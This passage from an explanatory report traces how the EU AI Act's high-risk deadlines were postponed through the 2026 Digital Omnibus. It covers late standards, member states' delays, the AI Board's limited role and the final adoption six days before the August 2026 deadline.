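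No infringement case over Article 70 is publicly known. Any later case should appear in the Commission's public register of infringement decisions. The Commission may still act on the delays, because it can take years to respond to similar failures. On 19 November 2026 it sent formal notices to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over the EU's Deforestation Regulation, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). These states had failed to designate authorities, or to notify the Commission of them, by 30 December 2023. At the same pace, the first notices about the AI Act would go out around June 2028.

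The Commission sent Bulgaria a letter even though the country had designated authorities for every product under the Deforestation Regulation except rubber. If the Commission were equally strict about the AI Act, states that have designated only some of their authorities could also face proceedings.

Governments' delays helped create one of the problems that the EU cited when it amended the Act. Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, lists late national governance and conformity assessment frameworks, along with late standards, as causes of a heavier compliance burden than expected.

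## The debate over postponing the Act's deadlines

The Board can discuss the AI Act's deadlines but has no power to change them. The dates are part of the Act, so moving them takes another EU law. Only the Commission can propose one, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must both adopt it. A government that wanted more time therefore had to persuade the Commission first.

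In 2025, "stop the clock" was the common name for proposals to postpone parts of the Act before they applied. Most of these proposals concerned the legal duties for high-risk AI systems. The Commission also considered a later start for the GPAI code. This delay would have needed no new law, because the code is voluntary, and would not have changed the legal duties of GPAI providers.

### Late standards

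The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. For example, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify how to measure it. Harmonised standards would supply these details. If a company follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Without standards, a company has to decide for itself what satisfies the requirements and defend that decision if an authority disagrees.

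In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver the standards by April 2025. According to Marcelin, they missed that deadline and then a second one, August 2025, which the Commission set in an updated request in June. The second date looked unrealistic from the start. More than 300 experts had met in Stavanger in May to work on the standards, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) described the meeting as preparation for finishing key standards in 2026. The drafting committee later indicated that the full set might not be available before December 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The rules for listed high-risk uses had been due to apply four months before that.

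In March the Board decided to give standards their own item on its June agenda, but neither the Board nor the Commission writes the standards. The Board's sub-group on standards surveyed national delegations about where they needed additional or clearer standards, and published the results. In July, when journalists asked about timing, a Commission spokesperson said the standards "will be ready when they will be ready".

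### From June to October 2025

On 6 June, telecommunications ministers met in Luxembourg and publicly debated a delay. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation* reports that Poland, which held the Council presidency and chaired the Board, promoted a stop-the-clock mechanism. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, the Czech Republic proposed postponing some parts of the Act by two years, Germany was open to later deadlines because of the missing standards, and Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called for a general moratorium on new digital rules.

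Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, warned the ministers that even discussing a delay made companies less willing to apply EU rules. But she did not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late.

In an interview published on 11 June, Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, said any delay should depend on whether compliance tools were ready, and he opposed an unconditional pause (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*). One danger was that industry, which helps write the standards, would use a postponement to slow that work.

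Standerski also wanted the option of pausing the GPAI rules if the code was not finished. He acknowledged that the timing did not work, since those rules would take effect in August and the Commission's legislative proposal was not due until the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, he proposed an informal agreement that the Commission would not take governments to court for failing to implement the law. This would have protected governments but left model providers' legal duties unchanged.

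Bertuzzi named the Board's 30 June meeting as one of the next places where the debate would continue. The best public evidence that the Board took it up is a Commission spokesperson's statement on 3 July. The spokesperson said that the Board was considering when the code should take effect and that late 2025 was an option, according to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025). The statement was about the voluntary code, so it does not show that the Board was considering a delay to the GPAI duties or the high-risk rules.

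The next day, spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out postponing the legal deadlines. "There is no stop the clock," he said in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), adding that there would be no grace period or pause. This sounded like the opposite of the previous day's statement, but the two are compatible because he said in the same answer that the start of the code was still open for discussion.

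Before the grace period was denied, Kroet (2025) reported in *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* that the Commission was considering extra time for companies that signed the code. Google had asked about this on 27 June, because the code and the AI Office's guidelines would come out only shortly before the rules applied. There was little need for a formal grace period, since the AI Office could not fine anyone under the GPAI rules for another year.

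Regnier did not rule out a change in the law. He pointed to the simplification package due later in the year and gave no clear answer when a journalist asked about an interview with Virkkunen. According to the journalist, she had said that the Commission would decide on a pause the following month and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final.

Also on 4 July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Decision to pause EU AI Act may come at next AI Board* that a decision on a pause might come at the Board's 18 September meeting. The Board could at most have reached a political understanding, because a legal delay needed a Commission proposal. The European Commission's list shows no Board meeting in September, so the meeting may have moved to 24 October, the next date listed.

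Denmark, which had chaired the Board since July, was still campaigning for a pause that autumn. Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* lists the Czech Republic, Finland, Lithuania and Portugal among the other states in favour, and reports that the Commission showed little inclination to reopen the issue. Two weeks later, on 24 October, the Commission told the Board that preparing the Digital Omnibus was one of its immediate priorities, according to the text ERTICO republished. It is unclear whether members discussed specific dates.

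### The arguments about a pause

Companies argued that they could not comply with rules whose practical details did not exist yet. CCIA Europe, an association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called on 26 June for a halt until all the missing elements were in place, Agence Europe reported. European companies such as Airbus, ASML and Mistral also wanted a pause. Olsen agreed and blamed the public authorities: "It's our fault if we're not ready." A company that designed its own compliance process in early 2026 might also have had to rebuild it once the standards arrived.

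One reply is that companies do not need the standards. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to governments, notes that harmonised standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them. Complying without them is more realistic for some companies than for others. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret the Act, but a manufacturer that needs an outside assessment cannot legally sell its product if no notified body is ready to do one, however much it spends.

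Civil society groups objected that a delay would leave people less protected. In a joint letter, they asked the Commission to enforce the Act and stop pursuing deregulation, according to Citizens Network Watchdog Poland's *Attempts to delay the AI Act are a threat to democracy* (2025). Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that under the Commission's proposals, which also covered data rules, a biased AI model could cause someone to be refused a loan without their knowledge.

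The legal effects of postponement support this objection. According to the Commission's presentation, no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until then, rights that depend on that category have no practical effect, including the right to an explanation of certain decisions under Article 86.

Some effects of the postponement last beyond the new deadlines. Under recital 39 of the amending law, once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting those rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. The original Act already had a grace period for existing systems, but the later deadlines give companies more time to qualify for it.

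Supporters of a pause could reply that rules offer little protection where no authority enforces them, as would have been the case in many countries in August 2026. But a pause on those grounds would reward governments for their own delays. At a round table in September 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, heard some member states call for a "limited and targeted" pause. The group warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause leads states to put off appointing their authorities.

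There was also a dispute about procedure. The groups behind the joint letter wanted a full impact assessment and an inclusive public consultation before any change. The European Commission's proposal listed a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" with stakeholders and a panel of small businesses. These answer much of the complaint about consultation, but they do not replace an impact assessment.

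Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, described Big Tech's strategy to Reuters as "Delay. Pause. Deregulate." At least one industry group, DIGITALEUROPE, wanted more than a delay. Its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argued that once the pause was in place, legislators could properly assess whether the Act worked and where it needed to improve. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk requirements excessive, was also disappointed that the EU had only given itself more time.

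### Fixed or conditional dates

Even people who accepted a delay disagreed about its form. In June 2025, Standerski described two extremes. Some people believed a conditional deadline would never arrive. Others said a fixed delay of, for example, six months would change nothing, because the tools might still be missing when it ended.

The Commission's proposal of 19 November combined the two approaches. The rules for listed uses would apply six months after the Commission formally confirmed that adequate support was available, and those for regulated products 12 months after. Support could mean harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) or Commission guidelines. If the Commission did not confirm this in time, the rules would still apply on set end dates.

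| Rules | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking by generative AI systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
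| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The condition could have brought the high-risk dates forward by several months. If the Commission had confirmed at the end of December 2026 that support was ready, the rules for listed uses would have applied from the end of June 2027, five months before their end date, and those for products from the end of December 2027, seven months before theirs.

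CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that businesses would have no firm date to plan for. The Commission replied that the end dates made the timetable predictable. It also promised to report on progress and pointed out that the end date for listed uses would apply if it had not confirmed readiness by 2 June 2027.

The Board met on 4 December, just over two weeks after the proposal, but no public account shows what members said about the new dates. The earliest detailed exchange on record took place on 15 December in the Antici Group, a Council working group that handled the omnibus. Governments asked what would happen if the standards were still not ready in December 2027. The Commission said it was preparing guidelines to substitute for the most delayed standards until the standards bodies finished them.

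The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), a paper for the same meeting, discussed who should judge readiness. The Commission had proposed to decide alone. The Danish presidency asked governments whether they supported this, wanted a stronger role for member states or the AI Board, or preferred dates that did not depend on support tools. The second option could have given the Board a say in when the high-risk rules began.

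The Parliament chose fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty. It adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council agreed on the same dates, the end dates in the Commission's proposal. The legislators therefore gave up an earlier start, but probably lost little. By 21 October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, according to Marcelin. An earlier start would have required the Commission to accept guidelines or common specifications as adequate support.

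Fixed dates do not solve the problem Standerski described, because the rules will apply in December 2027 even if most of the standards are missing. Under Recital 40 of the new law, the Commission should have support measures in place in time, but the recital gives it no control over the standards bodies.

### Six days before the deadline

The omnibus had to become law before 2 August 2026, or the original date for listed high-risk uses would stand. Bracy (2026) reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that negotiators from the Parliament and the Council met for 12 hours on 28 April without reaching a deal. They already agreed on the dates but disagreed over AI in products such as medical devices and toys, which the Parliament wanted to regulate mainly through the laws for each sector. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's own lead negotiators, warned that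 this would split the Act into twelve separate compliance systems.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, said that European companies which "did their homework" now faced "regulatory chaos". Companies preparing for the August deadline did not know whether they had three months left or nineteen.

The negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. The final law moves machinery to the sector-based approach. For other regulated products, it lets the Commission limit requirements that duplicate equally protective EU product rules. The Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June.

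The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. EU laws normally enter into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August, but the legislators used an urgent procedure that shortened the wait to three days. Without it, the high-risk rules for listed uses would have applied for 11 days before the postponement took effect.

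### Evidence of the Board's influence

The adopted law cites the lateness of the standards as one reason for the delay, and several Board members had stressed the importance of those standards in March 2025. But governments, companies and industry associations were making the same point publicly by June, so the similarity does not show that the Board persuaded anyone.

The chair may have given supporters of a delay an advantage. Both governments that chaired the Board in 2025, Poland and Denmark, argued for some form of postponement, and the chair helps set the agenda. But both also held the Council presidency, which gave them a more direct route to the Commission and other ministers.

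The Commission's list of documents endorsed by the Board includes no opinion or recommendation on the dates. The Council adopted its negotiating position a week before the Commission reported, on 20 March 2026, that the Board had received an update on the omnibus talks. Fixed dates also meant that no one had to judge whether support tools were ready, which removed the role that the Danish paper had suggested for the Board. The law did give the Board the task of adopting recommendations on how to promote AI literacy.
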